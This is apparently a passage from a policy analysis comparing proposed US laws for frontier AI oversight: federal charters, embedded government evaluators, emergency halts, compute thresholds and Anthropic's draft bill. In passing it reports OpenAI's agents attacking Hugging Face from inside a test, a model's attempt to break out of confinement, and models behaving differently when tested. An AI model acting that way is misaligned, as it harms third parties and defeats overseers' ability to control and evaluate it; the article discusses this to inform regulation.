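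Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their riskiest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and its executives would certify its safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. The certification could cover models the company never sells. However, a company worth $1 billion or more would need its charter from Congress, so each leading developer's right to operate would depend on a political vote.

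### Government evaluators inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft would put government evaluators inside companies, where private evaluators now work by invitation. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model in an emergency if it posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, a rule that might have let Hugging Face recover its losses from OpenAI.

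The draft goes beyond testing by letting officials control the speed of development. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into building them, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs such as compute are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, but they don't account for improvements in training methods. Suppose a rule allowed each training run at most three times the compute of the last. After a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the next could use 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If training methods also became three times as efficient between the two runs, the new run would achieve as much as the old methods would with nine times the compute of the last run. A limit on capabilities would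 avoid this problem, but it requires tests that measure capabilities reliably.

A limit on automated research also has to define what counts as automated research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether that would include engineers using a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model, or an agent running experiments and picking the best results. Frontier developers already do a good deal of this, so a broad ban would disrupt ordinary work, but a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

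On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a simpler way to slow AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a company produced a new model every six months and could do nothing during a 90-day wait, it would produce one about every nine months. The real slowdown would be smaller, because its researchers and older models would keep working. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

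### A model that never leaves the company

A hypothetical company finishes training a model on 1 March. By 15 March, its own tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The company decides not to sell the model and uses it to help build the next one.

The White House accord covers training as well as use, so the internal team and the auditor should both find out about the model. Neither has to tell the government, so officials would learn of it only if the company or an informant told them. Even then, the accord would give them no power to act.

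A compulsory audit would legally require an outsider to examine the model. If the company had its yearly audit in January, though, the next one would be about ten months away. State officials might learn of the model's capabilities sooner from the quarterly summaries that California and New York require. They could then penalise the company for any duty it had neglected, but it might not have neglected any if it had assessed the risk and followed its own framework.

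Incident reports would not necessarily help either, because having a dangerous ability is not an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally require actual harm for an event to count as an incident. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require harm, so it might have covered a model's failed attempt to break out.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, a power that seems broad enough to cover this model. But the Secretary would first have had to learn that the model existed, then show that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would argue that the model was confined to its own data centre. That argument has been less persuasive since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

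The licence in the MONITOR Act would not stop this company, because approval is a condition of release and the company never asks for it. Licensing could even make matters slightly worse, since slow or uncertain approval would give a company one more reason to keep its best model for itself.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model before the company used it, so the government should know about it by late March. Officials would have a strong case for intervening if the model failed a federal safety standard. But the Commerce Secretary's ordinary power is to block a release, and this company plans none. Officials might therefore have to use the emergency power, and the company would again argue that the danger was not immediate. The bill could avoid this dispute by stating that the power to block covers internal use.

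The company could also call its work research and deny that it had deployed anything. Outsiders might have trouble disproving that claim under the other designs, but an evaluator based in the building could see that hundreds of engineers were using the model every day.

The timetable is the draft's biggest weakness, as Hashim and colleagues point out. If Congress passed the draft on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. In those 18 months, a company working at the research pace METR estimated for Anthropic would do what used to take about 34 months. Officials could order emergency halts almost immediately, but the evaluators who could tell them when to do so would arrive much later.

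### Do the largest companies gain from strict rules?

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A licence that few can afford would also protect the companies that already have one. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

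Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act ties its main duties to large spending on AI research so that smaller companies can concentrate on building. Anthropic's published framework would also cover few start-ups. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover a developer only if its models were very large and it also had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

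The largest companies may do more harm by making the rules too weak. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not on that list, although Anthropic's own CB-1 threshold covers them along with biological weapons.

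Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, and would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

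Anthropic has an interest in these limits after its 18 days without Fable 5, but that does not make all of them wrong. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection for any company, while the list of permitted dangers mostly protects developers. Amodei's November outline is stricter because it calls for assessments before training and before internal use. Legislators need technical advice from developers, but they can publish it and ask people with no stake in the companies to review it.

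### Do regulators know enough?

A government needs staff who understand a model in order to judge it, but the companies pay much more than the civil service does. Models are also becoming harder to understand. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says it is getting harder to tell why they do what they do.

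Private examiners can pay higher salaries, but they bring a conflict of interest. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long used independent standards to test how products fail. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That is too weak, because a developer could still replace a strict evaluator the following year. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator assigned their evaluators.

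Government testing may be practical because there are so few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. A team of six for each developer, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would require 30 evaluators, who would cost $12 million a year at $400,000 each. That is more than the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre but a very small sum for the federal government. Recruiting the evaluators would be harder than funding them, because Congress would have to let the regulator pay far above normal government salaries.

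Evaluators also do not need to know as much as the people who build the model, because they can require the company to demonstrate that the model is safe and then look for mistakes in the demonstration. Hatheway compares this to medicines, which American law requires companies to test in clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is useful but imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested.

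### What about developers below the threshold?

A compute threshold that exempts small companies can also exempt one with a dangerous model. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, so Congress would have to act every year or so to keep equally capable models covered.

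Spending thresholds could miss a small company that takes a strong open-weight model and trains it further on cyberattacks for a few million dollars, because its research spending could stay far below $1 billion.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this with tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Only the largest would have needed the full examination. Legislators could also require a company of any size to notify the regulator once a published test showed that its model had dangerous capabilities. A small company might not run the test, or might hide the result, but the rule would still give officials grounds to act once they found out. It would place very little burden on companies whose models are harmless.

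A small developer's model will usually match the leading developers' models from some months earlier. That delay helps defenders much more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, so a regulator has more reason to include small companies in its rules on biology than in its rules on cyberattacks.

### Protecting developers from the state

A government could also use any power in these bills to punish a critic. Schiff, who wants the government to license models, called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "hostile" and "dictatorial" in an interview with The Verge that AIChief reposted. Yet all three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the president can dismiss at will.

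Leaving the law unchanged also carries risks for developers. Commerce stopped Fable 5 without a published standard, and the president can pressure a company without any new law. A statute that defined when officials may act and how a company can appeal could therefore protect developers better than they are protected now, but only if it replaced the informal powers or limited their use. Otherwise, the government could use whichever powers had fewer conditions.

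The first safeguard is a published standard. If a regulator announces which tests a model must pass, a company can show that its model passed them and that a rival's model with the same score received permission. Officials can publish which dangerous abilities they test for and what level counts as a failure while keeping the test questions secret.

A company also needs written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide before a model stops, which protects the company but takes time in an emergency. Congress could instead let the Commerce Secretary halt a model immediately and make the order lapse unless a judge extends it. Temporary restraining orders in federal court work similarly: a judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it generally expires within 14 days. If Congress had applied that limit to the June letter, the government would have had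 to defend its evidence in court before the eighteenth day or let Fable 5 return. The judge could review classified evidence in private, with help from an independent technical expert.

Independence from the executive is harder to achieve. Congress could put the regulator under a commission whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. The regulator's funding may be easier to protect. Jayapal's charter authority would get its funding from company fees and take advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general. Fees would keep a president from cutting off the regulator's money, but they would also make its budget depend on the industry's success.

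State laws offer some protection against a federal government that is lenient with companies it favors. If federal officials ignored a dangerous model from one of those companies, Illinois could still demand an audit and California could still sue. This is a good argument for the three December bills, which leave stronger state laws in place, and against Anthropic's draft, which would override some of them. But companies would face several sets of rules, and state officials can have political motives too.

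None of these measures would stop a government from taking a dangerous capability for itself. A government evaluator might watch a model find hundreds of unknown flaws in foreign software, a capability that an intelligence agency would want. Under Trump's June order, the director of the NSA, which uses such flaws to spy, already decides which models count as covered.

Congress could separate model evaluation from offensive hacking by placing evaluators in a civilian body, forbidding them to pass on working attacks, and requiring them to report the flaws those attacks exploit to the software's makers. An inspector with access to the evaluators' records could check that they complied. One drawback is that the agencies that attack foreign networks also help to defend American ones, and they would learn less about coming threats. The government could still buy the same model openly, but that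 would require a contract and payment, and the company could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

### Could Congress pass any of this?

The three December bills have almost no chance of passing before this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new one, which will be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

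Passing a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.
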